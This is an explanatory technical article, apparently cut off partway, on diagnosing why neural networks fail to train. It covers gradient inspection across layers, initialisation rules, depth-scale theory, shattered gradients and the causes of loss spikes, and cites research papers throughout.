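# Diagnosing why a neural network failed to train: gradient inspection, layer-level attribution and their limits

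## How a network trains and how training fails

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, from a few thousand to hundreds of billions. Training tries the network on example data and corrects the numbers. A training run can fail by never improving, by improving for weeks and then collapsing, or by producing a network that does something other than what its engineers intended. To find out why, engineers examine how large the corrections to each part of the network were, which parts made the results better or worse, and what happens when they repeat the run with one thing changed. These methods provide different kinds of information, and an engineer who mistakes one kind for another can fix the wrong thing.

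### Layers, the forward pass and the loss

Most networks consist of layers in sequence. A layer takes a list of numbers u, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and puts each result through a simple curve g, the activation function: z = g(Wu + b). Two common choices for g are the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without such a curve, a stack of layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication. Engineers often say "weights" for the weights and biases together.

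In the forward pass, an example enters the first layer, each layer's output becomes the next layer's input, and the last layer's output is the prediction. A loss function scores the prediction with a single number, where lower is better. For classifiers and language models, this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30. Each training step averages the loss over a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch, and training runs for thousands or millions of steps. The plot of loss against steps is called the loss curve.

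### Backpropagation

Lowering the loss requires calculating how it would respond to a small change in each weight. This rate of change is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. If it equals 3, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per weight. A network can have a billion weights, too many to inspect individually, so engineers usually reduce the gradient to its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares), called the gradient norm, either for the whole network or for one layer.

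Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one sweep from the output back to the input. It is an application of the chain rule, by which the derivatives of nested functions multiply. Write hₗ for the output of layer l, aₗ for the value in that layer before the activation function, and δₗ for the derivative of the loss L with respect to aₗ. Then:

```
δₗ₋₁ = g′(aₗ₋₁) ⊙ (Wₗᵀ δₗ)
∂L/∂Wₗ = δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ
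```

⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The forward pass stores every a and h. The program differentiates the loss at the output to get the last layer's δ, then works backward, applying the first line to get the δ for each earlier layer. The second line turns each δ into the gradient for that layer's weights.

The first line means that an early layer's gradient includes a factor from every later layer, so a strange reading near the input may originate in a much later layer. The second line means that a layer's gradient can be small because the signal passed back from the output is small or because the input from the previous layer is small.

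### From gradient to update

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. Gradient descent, the simplest, moves every weight a little against its derivative. With θ for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step:

```
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ
```

Engineers call this stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the gradient comes from a minibatch. Momentum adds a memory, so that steps in a consistent direction build up and steps that alternate cancel out:

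```
mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + gₜ
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η mₜ
```

With β at 0.9, a gradient that never changes ends up producing steps ten times as long as plain gradient descent would take.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced and which *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most common optimisers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

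```
mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ
vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²
m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ),   v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)
```

Both averages start at zero and so are too small at first; the third line corrects for that. The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by √v̂, multiplying every gradient by a thousand scales the top and bottom of the fraction together and leaves the step almost unchanged. On the first step, each weight moves by about η, whether its gradient is 10 or 10⁻⁶. A weight whose gradient is too small to move it under plain gradient descent may therefore still move under Adam.

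### The settings and devices around the update

A hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose, unlike a weight, which training adjusts. The learning rate is the one they give the most attention. If it is too small, progress is very slow, and if it is too large, each step overshoots and the loss rises. Warmup starts the learning rate near zero and raises it to its target over the first part of the run, usually linearly. Nearly everyone uses warmup, though Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, say the theoretical reasons for its success are poorly understood.

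Weight initialisation is the choice of starting weights, which engineers draw at random. The spread of the draw matters a good deal in a deep network. For ReLU layers, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2/n) in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. This spread was chosen to keep signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer. The random seed is the number that fixes the computer's random draws, typically the starting weights and the order of the data. One run may therefore fail when another with the same settings but a different seed does not.

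Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network as it runs. Batch normalisation (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) subtracts each value's mean over the minibatch, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Many language models instead use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides each example's vector by its root mean square.

A residual connection adds a block's input, x, to the output of its layers, F(x), so the block computes y = F(x) + x (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). The layers only have to produce the difference between y and x. During backpropagation, the gradient can also reach x through the addition, without passing through those layers.

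Gradient clipping limits how far one very large gradient can move the weights. When the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold, the program scales the whole gradient down to that threshold and keeps its direction. For example, if the norm is 50 and the threshold is 1, the program divides every entry by 50. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed this method in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*.

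The number format determines how precisely the computer stores these values. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and BF16 uses 16. Both give 8 bits to the exponent, so they cover nearly the same range, but BF16 has only 7 bits for the digits where FP32 has 23 (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019, *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*). The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes BF16 as the most common format in language-model training, with FP32 kept for operations such as the optimiser's updates, where these rounding errors would add up.

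A current recipe combines most of these. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, trained a language model of 375 billion parameters with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The learning rate rose to a peak of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ over 4,500 steps, and the team clipped gradients whose norm exceeded 1.0. The forward and backward passes ran in BF16, with a master copy of the weights kept in FP32. An engineer may have to suspect any of these choices when a run goes wrong.

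### What failure looks like

A training failure is a run whose loss does not behave, or one that trains the wrong thing while the loss behaves perfectly well. The loss curves look like this:

- The loss never falls: a flat line from the first step, often at the value that blind guessing would give.
- The loss diverges: the curve climbs ever more steeply until the numbers overflow and the log shows NaN, "not a number", the computer's result for an undefined sum such as infinity minus infinity.
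- The loss spikes: a smooth decline with a sudden peak in it, after which the run recovers or does not.
- The loss stalls: a normal decline that levels off well above where it should have ended.
- The loss falls while the wrong thing is trained: a curve that looks healthy throughout.

That last failure can come from a silent fault, which corrupts training without causing an error message or an odd-looking loss. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plumbline* that a falling loss curve shows only that the model is fitting the data it receives, not that the program prepared the right data.

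The shape of a loss curve is weak evidence of what caused it. According to *TFCheck* (2019), a loss that jumps up and down may indicate an unsuitable learning rate or merely small minibatches. The same cause can also produce different curves. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) explain in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* that a learning rate far too high for the network makes the loss diverge under SGD, but under Adam may leave it near its starting value. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) report in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that faulty hardware can produce spikes, divergence or stalled progress.

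### Four questions about a failure

"Why did it fail?" combines four questions, each with a different kind of answer. A symptom is what went wrong, an abnormal reading such as a flat loss or a vanishing gradient. A location is where it went wrong, such as a layer. A counterfactual cause is what would have had to change to prevent the failure, and the direct way to establish one is an intervention, a rerun with one thing deliberately changed. A mechanism is how the failure happened, the chain of steps that led to it from the starting conditions.

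A toy network is enough to show the difference between them. It is a chain of ten layers, each a single sigmoid unit, that must tell numbers between 0 and ½ from numbers between ½ and 1. Every weight starts at 1 and every bias at −½. The engineer trains it with plain gradient descent, and the loss stays at 0.69, or ln 2, which is the loss from giving both classes equal probability for every input.

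A flat loss is a symptom that doesn't show where or why training failed, because the loss is a single number for the whole network. *DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2022) lists several possible root causes for a loss that fails to decrease: bad training data, too many or too few layers, a learning rate that is too high or too low, and a wrong activation function. It covers eight symptoms, and the learning rate is a possible cause of every one.

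The engineer therefore reads the gradients layer by layer. For a single training example, the gradient that reaches the first layer is some 260,000 times smaller than the gradient at the last. The abnormal reading is at the first layer, but that layer isn't broken. It started out exactly like the other nine, and the weights that multiply into its gradient belong to layers two to ten, so changing the first layer alone would not make that gradient larger. In large systems, too, the symptom can appear away from the fault. Wen and colleagues note that when one process in a distributed job has a fault, the visible symptom is that the other processes are waiting.

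Next the engineer starts again with every weight at 4 and every bias at −2, changing nothing else, and the network trains. The original initial values are therefore a counterfactual cause of the failure, meaning that it would not have happened with different ones. There may be other such causes, since a shorter chain or a set of residual connections might also have allowed the network to train. The engineer still cannot tell from the rerun how the original values caused the failure, because larger weights would help in either of two cases. The corrections may have faded on their way back to the early layers, or the input may have faded on its way forward until all inputs looked alike by the tenth layer.

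To identify the mechanism, the engineer has to measure how the gradient and the signal change from one layer to the next. All the units in this chain sit at the sigmoid's midpoint, where its slope is ¼. With a weight of 1, each layer therefore passes back a quarter of the gradient it receives, and the updates to the first layers are too small to matter. On the forward pass, differences between inputs also shrink to a quarter at each layer. Both explanations are therefore correct for this chain, which the engineer could not have learned from the rerun alone.

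Correctly explaining one fault may not be enough to fix training, because the network could have another. Suppose someone had also randomly scrambled the training labels. The gradient would still shrink by a factor of four per layer, and the engineer's account of how it shrinks would still be right. Starting from larger weights would restore the gradient's size, but the network would still do no better than guessing.

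## What gradient sizes across layers reveal

In the ten-layer sigmoid chain, each layer passed back a quarter of the gradient it received, so the weights in the first layers barely changed. Backpropagation through any deep network involves similar repeated multiplication, so gradients can differ a millionfold between layers. The layer with the smallest gradient may therefore not be the faulty one.

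### The gradient as a product

Backpropagation turns the δ of one layer into the δ of the layer before. The Jacobian Jₗ is the matrix of derivatives of layer l's values aₗ with respect to the previous layer's values aₗ₋₁, and the backpropagation rule is a multiplication by its transpose:

```
Jₗ = Wₗ · diag(g′(aₗ₋₁))
δₗ₋₁ = Jₗᵀ δₗ
```

Here diag(·) is a matrix with the activation slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Repeating the step from the last layer, k, down to layer l gives:

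```
δₗ = Jₗ₊₁ᵀ Jₗ₊₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₖᵀ δₖ
```

If each Jacobian multiplies the length of the vector by about r, then the length at layer l is r^(k−l) times the length at layer k. Because the number of layers is in the exponent, even an r close to 1 can cause trouble. Over 100 layers, r = 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the gradient and r = 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. Engineers call the first a vanishing gradient and the second an exploding gradient.

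In the sigmoid chain, every Jacobian is a single number, the weight of 1 times the sigmoid's slope of ¼. Nine of them lie between the last layer and the first, so the gradient shrinks by the factor of about 260,000 found earlier. Measured from the network's output, the gradient also passes through the tenth layer's slope, so it shrinks to 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its size there. A sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so with weights of 1 the gradient always shrinks at least this much.

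A ReLU network needs a little probability. Suppose every layer has n units and the engineer draws each weight independently, with mean zero and variance s/n. Each entry of Wᵀδ is a sum of n products of a random weight and an entry of δ, so its expected square is (s/n)‖δ‖². There are n entries, which makes the expected squared length s‖δ‖². The ReLU then multiplies each entry by 1 if the unit's value is positive and by 0 if it is negative. At the start of training about half are positive, so half of the squared length survives. The squared norm therefore changes by a factor of s/2 per layer. For a network with fifty such layers below its output layer:

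| s | Squared norm, per layer | Norm after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 0.00000003 |
| 1.5 | × 0.75 | × 0.00075 |
| 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 2.5 | × 1.25 | × 265 |

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al.) derives this factor for both the forward and backward passes and recommends initialising with s = 2. The derivation assumes that the weights are independent of the gradient, which is a reasonable approximation only before training changes the weights.

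At s = 1.5, the first layer has the smallest δ and the last layers look almost normal. As in the sigmoid chain, the first layer's own weights don't appear in the product. Each matrix above it contributes the same factor, about 0.87, and doubling the weights of any one of them, whether the second layer's or the fiftieth's, would double the product. The first layer has the smallest δ because backpropagation reaches it last, after multiplying by all of these factors.

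### Which gradient to plot

Even this symptom may not show up, depending on what the training program logs. For a single example, the gradient of a layer's weights is δₗhₗ₋₁ᵀ, and its norm is the norm of δₗ times the norm of the layer's input. Glorot and Bengio (2010) pointed out in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that these two norms can change in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel.

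They cancel in the ReLU example. At s = 1.5 the forward signal shrinks at the same rate as the gradient, so the first layer has a tiny δ and a full-sized input, while the fiftieth has a nearly full-sized δ and a tiny input. The product is the same in every layer, about 0.00075 of what it would be at s = 2. A plot of weight-gradient norms would therefore be flat, but far too low. The bias gradient is δₗ itself, so plotting it would show the decline. Glorot and Bengio also found that, just after initialisation, δ shrank towards the input in networks with tanh units (tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1), while the variance of the weight gradients stayed roughly constant across layers.

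In the sigmoid chain, by contrast, units output about ½ in every layer, so the inputs don't shrink and the weight gradients fall along with δ.

### From recurrent networks to initialisation rules

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) is an early analysis of vanishing gradients in recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so a recurrent network reading 100 items acts like a 100-layer network with identical weights in every layer. The paper studies the simplest task that requires memory. The first few items of a sequence determine the answer, the remaining items are noise, and the network must give the answer at the end.

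They proved that such a network can store information robustly or pass a useful gradient back to the moment the information arrived, but not both. To protect the information from noise, the network must pull nearby states together so that small disturbances die away. But a function that pulls states together has derivatives smaller than 1, and the product of many such derivatives shrinks exponentially toward zero. In their experiments with a single tanh unit, training became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. Here the gradient vanishes because the network is doing what the task requires, not because its starting weights were badly chosen.

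Bengio and colleagues also noticed that a weight gradient can have an ordinary norm while containing almost nothing from time steps far in the past. All time steps share the same weights, so the gradient is a sum over steps, and the recent ones dominate it.

Glorot and Bengio studied the question in ordinary layered networks. The usual rule at the time was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). When units operate near zero, where tanh is close to a straight line of slope 1, this variance reduces the squared norm of δ to about a third at each layer. Keeping the forward signal constant would require a variance of 1/inputs, and keeping the gradient constant would require 1/outputs. They proposed a compromise, 2/(inputs + outputs), now known as Xavier initialisation after Glorot's first name.

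They also found a failure that doesn't fit the idea that layers contribute equally. In networks with four sigmoid layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer quickly went to zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat, and stayed there until about the hundredth pass through the data. With five layers, the outputs never recovered. One hypothesis is that the lower layers' random outputs are useless at first, so training teaches the output layer to ignore them by pushing the top hidden layer's outputs to zero. This blocks the gradient to every layer below. The failure shows that one layer can stop a whole network from training, even after a normal start.

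For ReLU networks of constant width, Xavier initialisation means s = 1, so the gradient norm halves every two layers. Kaiming He and colleagues compared it with s = 2 in image classifiers. With 22 layers, the gradient norms differ by a factor of about 2,000, and both networks trained, though the Xavier one started improving later. With 30 layers, the factor is about 33,000, and the Xavier network stalled completely. The two runs differed in the scale of the starting weights, so the comparison is an intervention and shows that this scale was a counterfactual cause of the stall. The 22-layer result also suggests that training with momentum can tolerate a lot of gradient shrinkage.

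The same formula explains why the deeper networks in the VGG family of image networks stalled when every layer's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. In a ten-layer example from He and colleagues, the recommended standard deviations run from 0.059 down to 0.021. Using 0.01 throughout makes the gradient at the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than it would be with those values.

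### The depth scale

How deep can a network be before it stops training? Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out an answer for very wide networks with random weights and a bounded activation function such as tanh. Let σ²/n be the variance of the weights, and let q be the variance that the values a settle to after several layers. Then:

```
χ = σ² · E[ g′(√q · z)² ],   z normal with mean 0 and variance 1
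‖δₗ‖² ≈ χ^(k−l) ‖δₖ‖² = e^(−(k−l)/ξ) ‖δₖ‖²
ξ = −1 / ln χ
```

Each layer multiplies the gradient's squared norm by χ, as it did by s/2 for ReLU. When χ is below 1, the depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the squared norm falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. This is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. When χ exceeds 1, ξ is negative and the gradient explodes, with its squared norm growing by a factor of e every |ξ| layers. The gradient keeps its size at any depth only when χ = 1.

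There is a second depth scale, ξ_c, for the correlation between two different inputs:

```
ξ_c = −1 / ln( σ² · E[ g′(u₁) g′(u₂) ] )
```

Here u₁ and u₂ are a unit's values for the two inputs, once their correlation has settled. When χ is below 1, all inputs become more alike with each layer, and ξ_c equals ξ. When χ is above 1, even two nearly identical inputs drift apart until the network's responses to them have little in common. ξ_c also determines how many layers back the gradients from two inputs stay correlated.

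Schoenholz and colleagues first checked the formula for gradient size by computing gradients on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units. The gradient norms rose or fell exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate, except near χ = 1, where the limited width mattered. The outputs in these networks settle at a constant size, so the weight gradients do show the decline.

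More importantly, Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts training. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers with different weight variances, on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using two optimisers. The networks trained successfully when they were no deeper than about 6ξ_c, and this limit didn't visibly depend on the data, the optimiser or the training time. The limit is about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ = 0.99. Over six depth scales, the signal shrinks by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The factor of six is empirical, and Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for it.

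In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They found that 6ξ_c again marked the boundary of what would train. They then used the theory to choose starting weights for a network of 10,000 layers, with no residual connections or batch normalisation. It trained, reaching 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and needed no more passes through the data than a network of 1,250 layers. This is good evidence that the theory describes something that really limits training, because few explanations of why networks fail could have been used to make this one train.

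The theory has limits as a diagnostic tool. It describes only wide networks before training, and the version for tanh doesn't cover ReLU, whose outputs have no upper bound and may never settle at a constant size. It also assumes that the forward and backward passes use independent weights, although they use the same ones.

### Average size is not enough

The same experiments contain early signs that gradient size alone doesn't determine whether a network trains. One comes from dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. According to Schoenholz and colleagues, dropout near χ = 1 leaves the size of the gradient stable but destroys the correlations between inputs and between gradients. Dropping as few as 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, a limit that ξ_c predicted well. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks with dropout should still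 have trained.

That separation may not fully hold. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) reports that when the backward pass uses the actual forward weights, a single depth scale governs both the size of gradients and their correlation, so gradient size may also suffer in real dropout networks.

Xiao and colleagues held average size fixed more directly. They trained a 4,000-layer network twice with the same weight variance, once with independent normally distributed weights and once with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. With independent weights, the network was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after about 60 passes through the data. With orthogonal matrices, it exceeded 60% after one pass and reached 95% after about seven.

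This is because χ is an average over directions. A matrix that scales one direction by 1.3 and another by 0.56 has the same mean squared stretch as a matrix that leaves both unchanged. In a product of thousands of random matrices, this imbalance grows until a few directions carry most of the gradient and the others almost none, which the norm of the whole vector doesn't reveal.

### Small gradients in runs that train

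So far a vanishing gradient has meant vanishing updates. That is true of plain gradient descent and of momentum, but under Adam a constant factor on a layer's gradients largely cancels out. What matters for learning is how far the weights move, and a more useful quantity to plot is the update-to-weight ratio of each layer:

```
ratioₗ = ‖change in the layer's weights in one step‖ / ‖the layer's weights‖
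```

If two layers have weights with a typical size of 0.02 and gradients with typical entries of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the first layer by 5% in one step and the second by 0.0005%. Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003 changes both by about 1.5% on its first step, because it divides each gradient by its own magnitude. The magnitude no longer cancels when gradients become as small as ε, the constant in Adam's denominator. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ gives half the normal step, and a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gives about 1% of it.

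Raw gradient sizes can be misleading in language models. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients in a 130-million-parameter transformer, a stack of residual blocks and the design behind nearly all current language models. During training, the norm of a layer's weights was 1,000 to 100,000 times the norm of its gradient. Earlier work on convolutional image networks had found ratios between 1 and 1,000. The language model's gradients had vanished by the standards of image networks, but the model trained well with Adam.

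With SGD, the final loss was more than 60% higher than with Adam, even after the learning rate was tuned. SGD's updates were about a hundred times smaller, and the weights stayed close to their starting values. Increasing the learning rate further made the run diverge. Glentis and colleagues traced this partly to frequent spikes in gradient size and added two kinds of clipping to control them. SGD could then run at learning rates of 100 to 300, up from a previous best of 0.5. In a billion-parameter model, this reduced the gap in validation loss between SGD and Adam from over 50% to about 3.5%.

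This intervention suggests that small gradients were harmful in combination with an optimiser whose steps were proportional to them and whose learning rate could not be raised. It does not show that small gradients stop training in general. An engineer who sees small gradients in an Adam run should check the updates before blaming the gradients. Glentis and colleagues found that larger batches made the gradient smaller relative to the weights, so two healthy runs with different batch sizes may give quite different readings.

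The update-to-weight ratio also doesn't distinguish learning from random movement, because it measures only the size of a layer's updates relative to its weights.

### Normal gradients in runs that train badly

The opposite case is a network with normal gradients that still trains poorly. He and colleagues had already seen this with their 30-layer ReLU network. The corrected initialisation fixed the stall, but the extra layers did not improve accuracy. The network ended with an error of 38.6% on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, against 33.8% for a 14-layer network.

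Later in 2015, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He and colleagues studied this degradation problem. They compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, both with batch normalisation but no residual connections. The deeper network had a higher validation error, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its training error was also higher throughout training, so overfitting does not explain the difference.

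In principle this shouldn't happen. One can build a 34-layer network that does exactly what the 18-layer one does, by copying the 18 layers and making the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. A good enough training method would find that solution or a better one.

He and colleagues found that the gradients had healthy norms, so they considered vanishing gradients an unlikely cause. Tripling the number of training steps didn't remove the problem, but adding residual connections did, with no additional parameters. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, below the 27.88% of an 18-layer residual network. This result identifies the missing connections as a counterfactual cause but doesn't explain how their absence caused the problem. He and colleagues guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the question open.

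The gap between the two plain networks on ImageNet is small, but on CIFAR-10 the same problem grew with depth, and a 110-layer plain network had an error above 60%. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison on simplified networks with ten random initialisations each. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times worse in plain networks and 1.5 times worse in residual ones. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, because the 44-layer plain network trained only at a tenth of the rate used for the others but made the same number of passes through the data.

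Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proposed a mechanism of training failure that does not change gradient norms. They looked at how the gradient changes with the input. Similar inputs give similar gradients in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but in a 24-layer network the gradient varies so much from one input to the next that it looks like white noise.

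The calculation extends the one for gradient size. With s = 2, a layer's weights double the expected squared length of δ, but only half the units are active, which cancels the doubling. The overlap between the gradients of two different inputs depends only on units active for both. If the two sets of active units are unrelated, a quarter of the units are active for both, so the overlap is multiplied by 2 × ¼ = ½. The norm therefore stays constant while the correlation halves at every layer, falling to about 0.001 after ten layers and effectively zero after fifty.

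This matters because training averages the gradient over a minibatch. The average of 256 identical gradients of length 1 also has length 1, but if the gradients are unrelated, they mostly cancel, leaving an average of length about 1/16 in a direction that the next minibatch will not repeat. On CIFAR-10, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the averaged gradient, relative to its variation within the minibatch, shrank with depth, and much faster in plain networks than in residual ones.

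The assumption that two inputs share a quarter of the units holds on average with batch normalisation, which the plain networks of He and colleagues used. Without it, deep ReLU units tend to be active for all inputs or for none. Residual connections slow the loss of correlation because part of the gradient passes through the additions, where no unit can set it to zero. In a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation and each block's output scaled down to a tenth, the theoretical correlation is about 0.7. Residual connections alone do not guarantee stable gradients. In the simplified blocks that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, which have neither normalisation nor rescaling, the variance of the gradient doubles with each block, which would multiply the norm by more than 30 million over fifty blocks.

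To test whether shattering harms training, they designed starting weights that avoid it. Each unit comes in a mirrored pair, arranged so that the whole network starts as a linear function. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradients aren't shattered. On CIFAR-10, plain networks of up to 198 layers with these weights performed about as well as residual networks. Plain networks with the standard initialisation got steadily worse with depth, even when they had the same paired units.

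The result fits the theory, but the new starting weights were both mirrored and orthogonal, while those of the comparison network were neither. The 4,000-layer experiment of Xiao and colleagues shows that orthogonality alone can make a very large difference, so a cleaner test would include orthogonal weights without the mirrored arrangement. The analysis also covers only the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease later and described its effect on the course of training as an open problem. Shattered gradients are therefore a plausible mechanism for the degradation that He and colleagues found, with some experimental support, but not an established one.

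### Reading a layer-by-layer plot

A plot of the norm of δ against layer number, on a logarithmic scale, is most informative in the first steps of training. A straight slope means that each layer changes the gradient by about the same factor, so the likely cause is a choice that affects all layers, such as the spread of the starting weights or the activation function. A sudden step between two neighbouring layers suggests a local fault. If one matrix has weights ten times too small, for example, every layer below it has a gradient ten times too small, so the place to look is the top of the step rather than the lowest point of the curve. If the gradient is exactly zero below some layer, perhaps every ReLU unit in that layer is switched off.

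If gradient norms are similar across layers, the gradient is not shrinking or growing exponentially with depth, at least at that moment and for those examples. Similar norms don't show whether the gradients from different examples agree, or whether a few directions account for most of their length. Agreement can be measured by dividing the norm of the averaged gradient by the average norm of the single-example gradients. This ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and about 1/√B if the B gradients in a minibatch are unrelated. A low ratio doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement, since randomly scrambled labels could also make the gradients point in different directions.

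If the curve is level but low, that is a reason to check δₖ, the gradient at the output. A small δₖ makes the whole curve low, and it may be small because the network already predicts these examples well. Dividing every value by the norm of δₖ removes the effect of its size, so the curve shows only how the gradient grows or shrinks between layers.

Logged gradients can mislead in networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Some programs add the decay to the gradient before logging it, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that the total may then look large enough even when the part that comes from the loss has vanished. The pattern across layers can also change during training. Glorot and Bengio saw the decline of δ towards the input reverse very quickly once training began, so a plot from step 10,000 may be little help in explaining why the network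 made no progress in the first hundred steps.

When the plot shows a steep slope, the engineer can test whether the starting weights are the cause by rescaling them until the slope disappears and rerunning training with nothing else changed, as with the sigmoid chain.

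## Loss spikes and the rival explanations for them

Poor initialization can keep a network from learning at all, but it doesn't readily explain a loss spike weeks into a healthy run. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training the Ling family of language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer and sometimes reduce benchmark scores to near chance.

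Loss spikes have five main possible causes. The loss may curve too sharply for the size of the steps, or Adam's running average of squared gradients may be out of date. The logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities, may have grown too large. The spike may also come from a particular batch of data or from the rounding errors of a 16-bit number format. Several of these causes may contribute to the same spike. For instance, an out-of-date average causes a spike by making the steps too large for the curvature.

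### Curvature and step size

Close to a minimum, and along a single direction, the loss is roughly a parabola. Let x be the distance from the bottom and λ the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η then gives:

```
L = ½ λ x²,   gradient = λ x
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η λ xₜ = (1 − ηλ) xₜ
```

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means λ < 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than it started. A network has many directions, each with its own curvature, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, reaches the limit first.

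With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x changes sign every time but dies away. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1 and x grows 1.1-fold per step. A disturbance of 0.001 then takes about 72 steps to reach 1. Suppose that the gradient in all other directions has a steady norm of 10:

| Step | Distance x | Gradient along x | Total gradient norm | Loss added |
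|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 0.00001 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 0.37 | 10.0 | 0.003 |
| 56 | 0.21 | 4.4 | 10.9 | 0.45 |
| 72 | 0.96 | 20 | 22.4 | 9.6 |

The instability is present from step 0, but for more than 50 steps the total gradient norm rises by less than 10%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Measuring the gradient along the steepest direction would show it growing from the start.

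*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) summarises earlier findings, including those of Cohen and colleagues from 2021 and 2022, that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit of 2/η. If the learning rate then falls, sharpness rises further. If the loss were exactly quadratic, crossing the limit would make training diverge. In a network, the curvature depends on the weights, and the growing oscillation moves them towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. The loss can oscillate from step to step and still fall over longer stretches. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Because many healthy runs operate there, a sharpness slightly above 2/η does not by itself explain a failure.

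Momentum and Adam have different limits. Adam divides each weight's step by √v̂, so the relevant quantity is the preconditioned curvature, which for a single weight is the ordinary curvature divided by √v̂. If λ now stands for this quantity and √v̂ changes slowly, Adam's update becomes:

```
mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) λ xₜ
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η mₜ
     = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)λ) xₜ − β₁ xₜ₋₁
```

Exactly at the limit, x flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Setting xₜ₊₁ and xₜ₋₁ both equal to −xₜ gives:

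```
λ = (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁) η) = 38/η   for β₁ = 0.9
```

Cohen and colleagues published this limit for Adam in 2022. It is 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent because averaging the gradients cancels most of an oscillation that changes sign at every step.

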